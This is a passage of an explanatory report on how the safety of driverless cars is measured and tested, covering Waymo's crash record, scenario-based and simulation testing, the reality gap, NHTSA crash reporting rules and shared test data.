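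The record combines every software version since driverless service began. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse. It judges new versions by a separate process before release. The record is therefore good evidence that the fleet has been safer than average human driving on these streets, but weaker evidence about future software versions. It is no evidence about other companies, and Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for any of them because only Waymo publishes enough mileage. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously.

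### Why the record says more about injuries than deaths

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, compared with the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had at the benchmark rate. With 182 crashes, chance alone shifts the measured rate by only about 15% either way, far too little to explain an 82% reduction.

Fatal crashes are much rarer. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. (This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, where driving is safer per mile.) At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, so one or two events more or less change the conclusion:

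| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance of so few at the human rate | Highest plausible rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 6% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 15% | 2.9 |

With no fatal crashes, Waymo could claim that its fatal crash rate is no more than half the human rate, but if there were two, it could not show at the usual 95% level that its cars are any better than human drivers. The company doesn't publish fatal crashes as a separate category and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, against 58 expected, so the number of fatal crashes could match any row of the table.

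A precise estimate requires much more driving. Kalra and Paddock showed that measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, that requires 4.4 billion miles, or 16 times the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars are five times safer than human drivers, it requires 22 billion miles, because a safer fleet must drive farther to produce the same number of crashes.

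The drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but it does not show how large that drop would be, since the remaining crashes may be unusually severe. For deaths, Waymo also relies on simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The reliability of those percentages depends on how closely the simulated cars and people behave like real ones.

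## How do scenarios and simulators test what is rare or dangerous?

A test fleet may drive for months before another car cuts in dangerously close ahead of one of its vehicles, and engineers cannot then repeat the event to test the next software version. Scenario-based testing creates such situations on purpose. A scenario is a described sequence of events in a setting, used as a test case. Engineers can run it in a simulator, on a closed track or on a public road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, observe that the car industry largely resists proving safety by mileage, because of the cost and risk, and favours scenarios as a complement.

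### One cut-in, from words to test runs

Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, traces the method to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving. Engineers describe a scenario at four levels of detail. For a car that cuts in, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What engineers write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | On a straight road, a slower car moves from the next lane into the automated car's lane, just ahead of it |
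| Abstract | The same in fixed terms that software can read | Two lanes, cars A and B; B changes lane and ends up ahead of A; B is slower than A |
| Logical | A range for each parameter | A at 90 km/h, B at 54 to 90 km/h, gap of 5 to 50 m when B enters the lane |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | A at 90 km/h, B at 54 km/h, gap of 12 m |

Testers can run only concrete scenarios. Suppose the automated car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², while the other car keeps its speed. If the automated car is faster by Δv metres per second, it avoids a collision only if the gap is larger than

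0.5 × Δv + Δv²/(2 × 6).

For a difference of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, that is 13.3 metres. Three concrete runs then end as follows:

| Other car's speed | Gap at the cut-in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 72 km/h | 40 m | The cars come no closer than 35 m |
| 54 km/h | 15 m | The cars come within 1.7 m of each other |
| 54 km/h | 12 m | The automated car hits the other at a relative speed of 14 km/h |

Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Varying distance in steps of 1 metre and speed in steps of 1 km/h gives 1,702 runs. Adding ten durations for the lane change, ten lighting conditions and ten road surfaces raises the total to 1.7 million runs for one scenario with one other car.

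### How search finds failures

Testers can reach the dangerous combinations faster if each result guides the choice of the next test. For the cut-in, a search might work like this:

1. Run a few cut-ins with random values and score each by the smallest distance between the cars.
2. Keep the runs in which the cars came closest.
3. Change their values slightly, for instance by taking 2 metres off the gap.
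4. Run the new versions and return to step 2.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied such a search to the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source system for driverless cars. The study combined 30 transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to stopping at a stop sign, with 32 ways another car might move, 14 of which are cut-ins. The search varied the other car's position, manoeuvre and starting speed. It scored each run by the average distance between the cars, how far Apollo's car strayed from the middle of its lane and how far its heading differed from the lane's.

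The search ran 20,635 simulated tests and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes. Twenty of the 520 were collisions with a car that cut in. In at least 407 others, Apollo's car got stuck or failed to complete its task without colliding. One such failure happened at stop signs, where the software places an imaginary wall and removes it once the car has stopped properly. If the software recalculated its route just after the car's nose had crossed the line, it no longer recognised the stop sign situation and never removed the wall, so the car never moved again. Kim and colleagues patched four of the 15 causes, and those failures disappeared.

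The search could miss some dangerous situations. Each test contained only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction. The score also used the average distance over the whole run, which a near miss lasting half a second hardly changes.

Finding many failures does not by itself make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could repair dozens of such faults and barely lower the failure rate if one fault that caused frequent failures remained.

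Random driving can even be better than scenario-based testing at finding a fault, if the fault occurs in a common scenario. Suppose a fault occurs in only one of 100 logical scenarios, and testers divide 10,000 tests equally among them, so the faulty scenario gets 100 tests. If that scenario makes up 10% of real driving, 10,000 randomly chosen situations would include it about 1,000 times, and random testing is more likely to find the fault. If it makes up only 0.01%, they would include it about once, and scenario-based testing is far more likely to find the fault.

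### From frequent failures back to a real rate

About 2.5% of the tests of Apollo revealed a hazard, but this is not a failure rate for the road, because the search kept returning to combinations that looked dangerous. To estimate a real rate, testers need to know how often each kind of situation occurs in traffic. They can then use importance sampling: they test rare situations far more often than they occur, and give each result a smaller weight to make up for it. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the tests, the estimate from n tests is

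estimated failure rate = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes. The table works through 1,000 invented cut-in tests, in which the automated car fails if it comes within 2 metres of the other car.

| Gap at the cut-in | Share of real cut-ins | Share of tests | Weight | Tests | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 m | 90% | 10% | 9 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
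| 15 to 30 m | 9.9% | 30% | 0.33 | 300 | 3 | 0.99 |
| Under 15 m | 0.1% | 60% | 0.0017 | 600 | 120 | 0.2 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1,000 | 123 | 1.19 |

Weighting reduces the result from 123 failures in 1,000 tests to 1.19 in 1,000, about a hundred times lower. At that rate, a car that meets a cut-in every 10 miles would fail about once in 8,400 miles. The saving in tests comes from the last class, because a fleet would have to encounter about 600,000 ordinary cut-ins to see 600 as close as these.

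The three failures at medium gaps contribute five times as much to the estimate as the 120 at very small ones, so an engineer who wants to lower the real rate should start with those three. The test plan is weakest at wide gaps, where a single failure would have raised the estimate from 1.2 to 10.2 per 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, 100 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, which could add 27 failures per 1,000 cut-ins to the estimate of 1.2. Testers who run too few tests in easy situations because they expect no trouble can therefore end up with an almost useless estimate.

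The estimate also depends on the shares of real traffic in the second column. If medium gaps made up 20% of cut-ins instead of 9.9%, the estimated rate would nearly double. Zhao and colleagues call estimating these shares an established problem. New roads and roadworks make it harder by changing the shares over time. A guided search adds another difficulty, because testers may not know how likely it was to choose each test.

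### What coverage can count

Without a reliable rate, testers often use coverage to decide when to stop. They list what the tests should include and count how many of those items the tests have covered. The list may contain weather conditions and road types from the operational design domain, combinations of parameter values, or parts of the program. Kim and colleagues, for example, report that their tests ran 84% of the functions in Apollo's planning software and covered 63% of its decisions.

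A coverage figure depends heavily on how testers divide up a continuous quantity. Suppose they run nine cut-ins with gaps of 7, 12, 17 metres and so on to 47. If they divide the range from 5 to 50 metres into steps of 5 metres, they have covered 100% of it. With steps of 1 metre, the same nine tests cover 20%. No rule establishes which step size is right.

Full coverage does not reveal the remaining risk either. A test in every box shows only that the car passed at one point in each, and does not measure how often traffic produces the points in between. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk assessors will accept. They also point out that software engineers have known about this limit of coverage for decades.

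### Coverage when a neural network generates the test

Some newer simulators contain a world model, a neural network that generates the car's surroundings and changes them in response to what the car does. Testers can request a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and get a daytime scene with only cars in it. The simulator may also produce a crash that could never happen, for example because a road ends in mid-air. Counting requests or crashes would then overstate how much the tests have covered.

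Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, proposed in August 2026 to keep three counts apart:

- Requested coverage: the conditions that testers asked for.
- Realised coverage: the conditions that actually occurred in the simulated runs.
- Valid coverage: the realised conditions that remain after testers remove implausible runs, simulator errors and duplicates.

Under this stopping rule, testers may stop when the latest runs have added almost no valid coverage and almost no new types of valid failure, and the uncertainty about the failure probability is small. The share of simulator errors must also be below a limit, and no required condition may be missing. Testers choose all the thresholds.

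Cui and colleagues first applied the method to 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim, a simulator that generates traffic situations to uncover unknown dangers. They classed 690 of these, or 57%, as simulator errors. Each selection method then had to choose 100 events as test evidence:

| Selection method | Coverage | Valid failures | Errors or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24% | 15 | 55 |
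| Most dangerous first | 9% | 100 | 0 |
| Widest coverage first | 24% | 17 | 58 |
| WM-Cov | 23% | 99 | 0 |

Choosing for coverage alone filled more than half of the selection with events that are not evidence about the car. Choosing for danger alone avoided this but selected mostly a few types of event. In a second collection, which Cui and colleagues built to imitate the output of a world model, choosing for danger let in 25 errors or invalid events out of 100, and WM-Cov again let in none. There, the stopping rule ended the test after 66 runs, whereas choosing for coverage took 109.

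The zeros are less impressive than they look because WM-Cov heavily penalizes events that testers have already rated as errors, so it is bound to avoid most of them. Rating the events correctly is harder. When the researchers re-examined 141 events, the two sets of labels matched exactly in only 41% of cases, mainly because they differed on what counts as a duplicate. The labels for simulator errors matched perfectly, but the researchers were checking their own work.

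The study also tried DriveArena, an actual world-model simulator, with two driving programs. Of 360 requested runs, 304 produced a complete result and 56 only a partial one. Results were complete for 97% of the 5-second runs but only 72% of the 7.5-second runs, so a report that counted only requested runs would have hidden how many of the longer ones were incomplete.

WM-Cov makes test reports from learned simulators more transparent, but it does not settle how many scenarios are enough, and Cui and colleagues do not claim otherwise. New failures may stop appearing because the car handles everything, or because the simulator cannot generate situations in which the car would fail. The stopping rule can detect a missing condition only if someone has listed it.

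### From simulation to the road

Engineers usually replace the simulated parts of a test with real ones step by step. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, define the usual "in-the-loop" stages, in which the car's actions affect what it encounters next. For the cut-in, the whole chain might look like this:

| Stage | What is real | What the test can add |
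|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; the driving logic and the surroundings are models | Whether the braking rule is sensible |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | Whether the code follows the rule |
| Hardware in the loop | Also physical hardware, such as the car's computer | Whether the braking command comes in time |
| Vehicle in the loop | A physical car, with partly or fully virtual surroundings | How quickly the car actually slows down |
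| Closed track | Also the road and a soft dummy car | Whether the sensors detect the other car in time |
| Public road | Everything | How people really cut in |

A later stage of testing can give a different result from an earlier one. If the car's own computer takes 0.1 seconds longer than the desktop computer that ran the simulation, the car needs 14.3 metres instead of 13.3 to avoid the slower car. A cut-in at 14 metres then passes with software in the loop but fails with hardware in the loop.

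The names of the stages do not show exactly which parts of a test are real. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, for example, the car's software may receive artificial images, or the car's cameras may film a real, empty road. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend stating separately what is real and what is simulated for the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation, the vehicle's movement and the control computer.

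### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding run in the world. If the simulation is easier than real driving, the car can pass tests that it would fail on the road, which gives testers false confidence. If the simulation is harder than real driving, or simply wrong, it can cause false alarms, and engineers spend time on faults that the car does not have.

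Lambertenghi and colleagues published a survey of research on this gap in October 2026. They searched for peer-reviewed work in English from 2018 onwards, found 4,195 publications and kept the 235 that measure the gap or try to reduce it. About three quarters try to reduce it. The studies deal with these parts of the gap:

| Part of the gap | Example for the cut-in | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Simulated camera images lack glare from wet asphalt | 84 |
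| Scenario | The simulated road has no slope | 51 |
| The system as a whole | The car brakes later than in the simulator, for several reasons at once | 22 |
| Vehicle movement | The real brakes take longer to build up pressure | 21 |
| Behaviour of road users | Simulated drivers never hesitate halfway through a lane change | 15 |
| Several of these | | 42 |

Researchers measure the gap between simulation and reality in four main ways. In 107 studies, they compare sensor data or the performance of perception software, for instance by checking whether a detector finds as many cars in simulated images as in real ones. They compare the car's speed or path in 96 studies, physical quantities such as acceleration and steering in 37, and safety outcomes such as collisions in only 34. Only 61 studies use at least two of these methods, and only three use all four.

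This is a serious weakness for anyone relying on simulated tests. A simulator can produce beautiful images without predicting crashes any better, and a small timing error can determine whether the car in the 14-metre cut-in stops in time. To find out which differences matter, researchers have to trace an error from the image through the car's behaviour to the test result. Lambertenghi and colleagues ask for collections of paired simulated and physical runs that report how often both pass, both fail or the two disagree. They could not determine how many of the 235 studies trace errors this way.

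### Do simulated failures happen on the track?

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment that comes close to what the survey asks for. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and ran an older version of Apollo both in the simulator and in a real Lincoln saloon. In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road and hesitates halfway. They varied the pedestrian's start time, the distance walked before stopping and the length of the hesitation.

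Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% were unsafe, meaning the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The researchers chose seven cases to run on the track, two unsafe and five safe, and ran them 23 times in all with a dummy on a motorised platform. About eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
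|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

Simulation was useful for choosing tests. Five of the eight runs that it marked as unsafe were unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. But there were too few runs to estimate the rate of unsafe runs reliably. Even if the runs were independent, one unsafe run in 15 is compatible with a true rate of nearly a third, and repeated runs of the same case probably aren't independent.

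In the one case of false confidence, the car kept 5.85 metres away from the pedestrian in the simulator but only 1.94 metres on the track. Fremont and colleagues had classed this case as marginal because its settings were close to those of unsafe tests, and they write that a failure there was to be expected. But the simulated distance was larger than in one of the cases they had classed as robustly safe, so a large margin in a single simulated run did not guarantee a safe result.

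The track runs also differed from each other. In five runs of one case, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Other likely causes were errors in the car's starting position, a slight slope that the simulator did not model properly, sparser simulated laser data and different computers. When the researchers fed the values from the track back into the simulator and ran each test five times, the results still varied. The simulator itself always behaves the same way, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

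The failures had different causes. The collision happened after the software lost track of the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other unsafe runs, the planner kept switching between giving way and going first, and in one the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Better simulated images would help reproduce only the tracking failure.

Combining simulators may reduce the errors of each one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and gave priority to failures on which both agreed. The combination predicted failures better than either simulator alone. However, the study checked these predictions against a digital twin, which Lambertenghi and colleagues describe as a copy of a scaled-down car, so the result does not show that the predictions hold for the physical car. Two simulators can also make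 the same mistake, as two neural networks can.

Zhao and colleagues propose directly comparing the simulator's failure rate with the rate on the road. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. After the testers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and narrowly meets the 95% requirement.

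The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a rate of 2.83%, give or take 0.15 points, but that precision applies only to the simulator. The tolerance still allows the real rate to differ by 2 points, so it might be below 1% or close to 5%. Equal rates may also come from different failures, for instance if the simulated car has trouble with cut-ins and the real one with pedestrians. The method works worst for crashes, where people need it most, because 500 road scenarios will usually contain none.

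### What nine companies do

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports on interviews with nine practitioners about how they handle these problems. The interviews lasted about an hour each. The interviewees work at nine companies, mostly large vehicle manufacturers, in Belgium, China, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They include testers, engineers, a researcher and two managers, with 2 to 12 years of experience in automated driving.

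The test plan depends on how mature the system is and on its function, since parking and motorway driving need different scenarios, and none of the nine described a fixed plan. Eight of the nine described testing in the loop, and they may return to an earlier stage when software or scenarios change. They move tests into simulation to save time and money and to avoid danger, but keep physical tests for hardware faults, delays and sensor effects. A simulator good enough for testing the planner may be useless for testing perception.

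Teams combine several kinds of evidence to decide whether to release a system. One engineering manager compares the results with requirements the team set before testing. Others look at coverage, success rates and collisions. An engineer in the UK described releasing a system in steps, each with a mileage target, and a related test of whether the car still behaves as expected as the miles add up. A managing director in Japan treats the prescribed certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as a higher standard.

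Practitioners use judgement where these measures leave gaps. Two interviewees said they rely partly on experience when it is unclear how much testing is enough, and two said that time and resources influence how much testing is done. A system analyst in Sweden organises the evidence in a safety case but finds it hard to decide what "safe enough" means in its top-level claim.

Song and colleagues identified 13 challenges in four groups:

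| Group | Challenges | What practitioners do about them |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases that are less varied than traffic | Add scenarios from road data and from AI tools |
| Fidelity | The reality gap; perception that is hard to test in simulation; software that behaves differently once installed in the car | Use more realistic simulators; adapt the networks to the car's computer and test again |
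| Running the tests | Unstable systems; failures that nobody can reproduce; slow access to vehicle data; too little time and equipment | Upload data to the cloud and read vehicles remotely |
| Judging the evidence | Unclear acceptance criteria; weak safety arguments for learned components; no public benchmarks | Call for common standards and shared benchmarks |

The interviewees had no generally effective solution for three of these problems. Some critical failures happen only occasionally and do not recur under the same conditions, so testers, system owners and suppliers can spend a long time looking for a cause. None of the interviewees had a good way to define "safe enough", or to argue convincingly that a system with learned components is safe. They can keep adding scenarios, but they reported no established method for deciding when a collection is complete or realistic enough. More computing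 power would help with coverage or with the gap between simulation and reality, but would not settle what level of risk is acceptable.

Song and colleagues arranged their findings into a six-stage testing process that feeds data from the road back into new scenarios. No company has yet tried the whole process, and Song and colleagues do not claim that it makes testing more effective.

The study is useful for identifying problems but not for estimating how common they are. Seven of the nine interviewees were acquaintances of the researchers or contacts from earlier projects, and public calls on social media recruited nobody. The researchers interviewed one person per company and did not check their accounts against test records. None of the interviewees worked in the United States, where Waymo operates its driverless taxis. Later interviews produced few new themes. Song and colleagues take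 this as a sign that they had covered most of the themes, but the interviewees may have had similar problems because they came from a similar circle of contacts.

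## What data, examples and tools do engineers share?

The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed wanted public benchmarks and common standards, partly because each company tests mostly with its own data. For example, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, and other developers could learn a lot from knowing how the crews had placed the cones and what the cars' software detected. Some of this kind of information reaches other engineers through regulators, shared databases and published research.

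### Six kinds of record

| Record | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet logs | Sensor data, the software's decisions and the car's movements | Events the software did not notice, if the car saves only selected episodes |
| Crash reports | Collisions above a legal threshold, from many companies | Near misses and, in the US, the distance driven |
| Intervention reports | Moments when a person took over | Whether the person needed to take over |
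| Near-miss records | Close calls, which are far more common than crashes | Dangerous behaviour with nobody else nearby |
| Onboard recorders | The seconds before and after a triggering event | Events without a trigger, and earlier causes |
| Scenario databases | Situations that others can run as tests | How often each situation occurs, and usually the sensor data |

Fleet logs contain the most detail, but companies rarely share them and may not keep everything themselves. If a car's sensors produce 1 gigabyte per second, a ten-hour shift produces 36 terabytes, which is too much to send over a mobile network. Developers therefore program the car to save only certain episodes, such as hard braking, so it may save nothing when it fails to recognise cones but drives past them smoothly.

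Engineers can replay a log through a new software version to see whether it detects more. Replay works less well for testing decisions. If the old version braked and the new one would not have, the log still shows the view from a braking car and other drivers reacting to the braking. To find out what would have happened, engineers have to turn the log into a simulation, which introduces the reality gap between simulated and real driving.

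### What US companies must report about crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes on public roads that involve automated driving or driver-assistance systems. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. They cover a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The rules are stricter for automated driving than for Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road.

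| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the results above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
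| Only smaller property damage | Same deadline, but only if the automated car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. It also dropped a one-day deadline for some reports and ended most duplicate reporting of the same crash by several companies. The law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that some had expected the government to repeal the order altogether. Under the new threshold, a company does not have to report a light knock from behind on a stationary robotaxi, even if the robotaxi had stopped for no good reason. Totals from before and after June 2025 therefore count different things.

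When the order came up for renewal in 2026, several organisations asked NHTSA to require more. In its reply, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses, mileage or independent checks of the reports, arguing that these would burden companies and that checks would delay the information. It expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours to prepare.

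NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. This purpose is reasonable, since one strange crash can justify an investigation however far the fleet has driven. But the order can miss a serious defect because it defines a crash as a physical impact. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in Waymo's November recall involved a collision, so the company did not have to report them under the order.

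Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they learn about. NHTSA's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that some manufacturers receive data from the car almost immediately. Others may hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them, and may not learn that driver assistance was on. If two manufacturers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes, but one manufacturer learns of 95 and the other of 30, the second will look about three times safer.

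### Why crash counts mislead without mileage

The public data do not include the number of vehicles or the distance they drove. Two invented robotaxi companies show how much this matters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 40 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 2 | 5 |
| Crashes per million miles in city centres | 8 | 5 |

Company B has had a quarter as many crashes as Company A, but it has driven only a tenth as far, so its crash rate is two and a half times as high. But in city centres, where both companies have driven 2 million miles, Company A had 16 crashes and Company B had 10. Company A's overall rate is lower because it drove its other 18 million miles on quiet suburban roads.

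Researchers therefore need mileage for each type of road as well as the total. They also need data on enough crashes, since a difference between 16 and 10 could easily be due to chance.

### Human interventions

The best-known public record of human interventions is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated cars list the occasions when a person or the system ended automated driving. If the car has a safety driver, the figures depend heavily on that driver. Suppose two cars with identical software each drive 10,000 miles. A cautious driver takes over 20 times and a relaxed one 4 times, so the first car averages 500 miles between interventions and the second 2,500. The cars were still equally dangerous if two of the interventions in each prevented a crash.

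Engineers can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, but the result depends on how realistically the simulated road users react. Ranking companies by miles per intervention would create a bad incentive, because a company could raise its rank by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over.

The reports also cover tests without a driver in the car, but not cars in commercial service. A company could count how often its commercial cars request help from remote staff, but the count would miss a car that fails to detect a closed lane, because that car would not request help.

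### Near misses and onboard recorders

Near misses are common enough to reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, but engineers first have to define them. They often use time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. In the earlier cut-in, with a 15-metre gap and a speed difference of 10 m/s, the time to collision was 1.5 seconds, and the cars came within 1.7 metres of each other.

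A recorder that saved every event with a time to collision below 2 seconds would capture this cut-in, but it would also capture ordinary stops. A car braking gently, at 2.5 m/s², to stop 2 metres behind a queue still has 7 metres to go when its speed is 5 m/s. Its time to collision is 1.4 seconds, lower than in the cut-in. A useful trigger therefore also has to account for speed or braking. A trigger based on time to collision would also miss a car driving into an empty closed lane, because there is nothing to collide with.

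The European Commission proposed a time-to-collision trigger for automated cars' recorders in November 2025, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Associations of vehicle manufacturers and suppliers had submitted a position paper on the idea a few days earlier.

UN rules distinguish two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder saves measurements such as speed and braking around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving records what the automated system was doing, such as when it was switched on or asked the driver to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* lists the existing rules as Regulation 160 for event data recorders in cars, Regulation 169 for those in heavy vehicles, and Regulation 157 for the storage system in cars with automated lane keeping.

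A new UN regulation on automated driving, number 185, goes further by requiring images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the working group on recorders agreed in April 2026 to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it. The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the regulation in June with further amendments, including changes to the recording specifications (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). These changes probably affected this interval. The regulation is not yet in force. Under the procedure described by the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted six months after the notification of 30 July 2026 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

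SAE International's recommended practice *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) called for recording the 5 seconds before the event. It said no facts supported the idea that a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis. The Tempe crash suggests otherwise, because Uber's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and a 5-second recording would have missed that. A 7-second recording would have included the first detection, but it would not have shown how long the operator had been watching her phone.

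A recording is also useless if investigators cannot get it or trust it. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, lists further requirements for these storage systems. They must keep the data for a set period, let authorised people retrieve it in a standard format, prevent tampering and protect personal information.

### Sharing scenarios instead of recordings

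Companies can share what happened in a dangerous situation without sharing their recordings. WMG at the University of Warwick and the company Deepen AI set up Safety Pool, a database of driving scenarios that organisations can use in their own tests. For one of the closed lanes Waymo's cars encountered, an engineer might describe the road layout, the positions of the cones and police cars, and the speed of the traffic, but leave out the images and any details of Waymo's software.

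Standard formats make scenario descriptions easier to reuse. The industry association ASAM maintains two of the most widely used, OpenDRIVE for roads and OpenSCENARIO for the events on them. If scenarios are also labelled by weather, road type and other operating conditions, the developer of a campus shuttle can select those with pedestrians in daylight and skip those on motorways.

A description of a closed lane is enough to test whether a car's planning software responds correctly once it has the cones' positions. Testing whether the car's cameras can recognise the cones against a low sun also requires the glare, which was recorded in the images but is missing from the description. Engineers can add artificial glare in a simulator, but they then have to show that it resembles real glare.

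Databases also do not show how often each situation occurs in traffic, so engineers can use them to find faults but need other data to estimate a failure rate.

### Eleven examples from one workshop

Outside the car industry, there are few large fleets to collect data from, so researchers share worked examples instead. Farrell and colleagues based their workshop on 11 case studies:

| System | Evidence so far | What is missing |
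|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft that grasps debris | Proofs, monitors and laboratory tests | A reliable step from simulation to hardware |
| Drone that inspects mines | Hazard analysis, laboratory tests and simulation | Stronger evidence from harsh underground conditions |
| DAISY, a triage assistant | Rules that clinicians can examine | Tests with real patients |
| Warehouse robots in the ARIAC competition | Monitoring in simulation | A step from the competition to industry |
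| Underwater vehicle that follows pipes | Analysis of its neural networks and control loop, plus simulation | A way to deal with uncertain surroundings |
| MASE, research on how cars make decisions | Abstract models of traffic | A link to full-scale driving |
| Care-O-bot, a home assistant | Model checking of its behaviour rules | Coverage of different users and changing homes |
| BERT 2, which hands over table legs | Proofs, simulation and experiments checked against each other | Results for broader tasks |
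| Fire-fighting drone | Models, simulation and tests against expected behaviour | Assured perception and approval to operate |
| Robot for nuclear inspections | Model checking, monitoring and simulation | Assurance acceptable to the nuclear industry |
| CoHoMa, a French Army challenge | Early experiments and simulation | A decision on which tasks robots do alone |

Some examples involve problems that a driverless car does not. Users of the Care-O-bot can combine existing behaviours into new ones, so its developers need a check that works after the robot has left the laboratory. In the CoHoMa challenge, people in a vehicle direct robots across a field and must avoid detection. The organisers do not say which tasks the robots must do autonomously, but the researchers still want guarantees for basic behaviour, such as turning back when communication fails.

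The set covers many industries but is weak on machine learning. Farrell and colleagues describe learning as "not central" in eight of the 11 case studies, and the only case study about cars uses abstract models of traffic. The examples are therefore better for comparing ways to check explicit decisions than ways to check learned perception, where conventional methods work least well.

The selection also reflects who attended. Nine of the case studies cite work that at least one participant co-wrote. This helped the discussion because someone in the room knew the details, but it makes these cases a poor sample of the systems companies build.

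### Ten criteria applied to two systems

One group at the workshop defined ten criteria for comparing the systems and scored each from 0 to 5. The table applies these criteria to DAISY and the fire-fighting drone, using illustrative scores based on descriptions of the two systems, not the group's own scores. A higher score means more of the quality in the first column.

| Criterion | DAISY | Fire-fighting drone |
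|---|---|---|
| Openness of the surroundings | 2: a hospital department | 4: outdoors, close to buildings |
| Risk (severity times probability of failure) | 4: a wrong diagnosis | 4: a crash, or a fire it fails to put out |
| Change in surroundings, requirements or design | 2: clinical rules change from time to time | 3: conditions differ at every fire |
| Software complexity | 2: a set of explicit rules | 4: vision, navigation and aiming |
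| Hardware complexity | 2: medical sensors | 4: a drone with two cameras, a pump and a moving nozzle |
| Perception complexity | 1: measurements and answers to questions | 5: finding a fire in camera images |
| Regulation | 5: medical rules | 4: flights near homes |
| Uncertainty about the surroundings | 3: patients may describe symptoms badly | 5: smoke, wind and heat |
| Human control | 5: a clinician makes the decision | 2: a person supervises the flight |
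| Speed at which a person must take over | 1: there is time to think | 5: the drone may be seconds from a wall |

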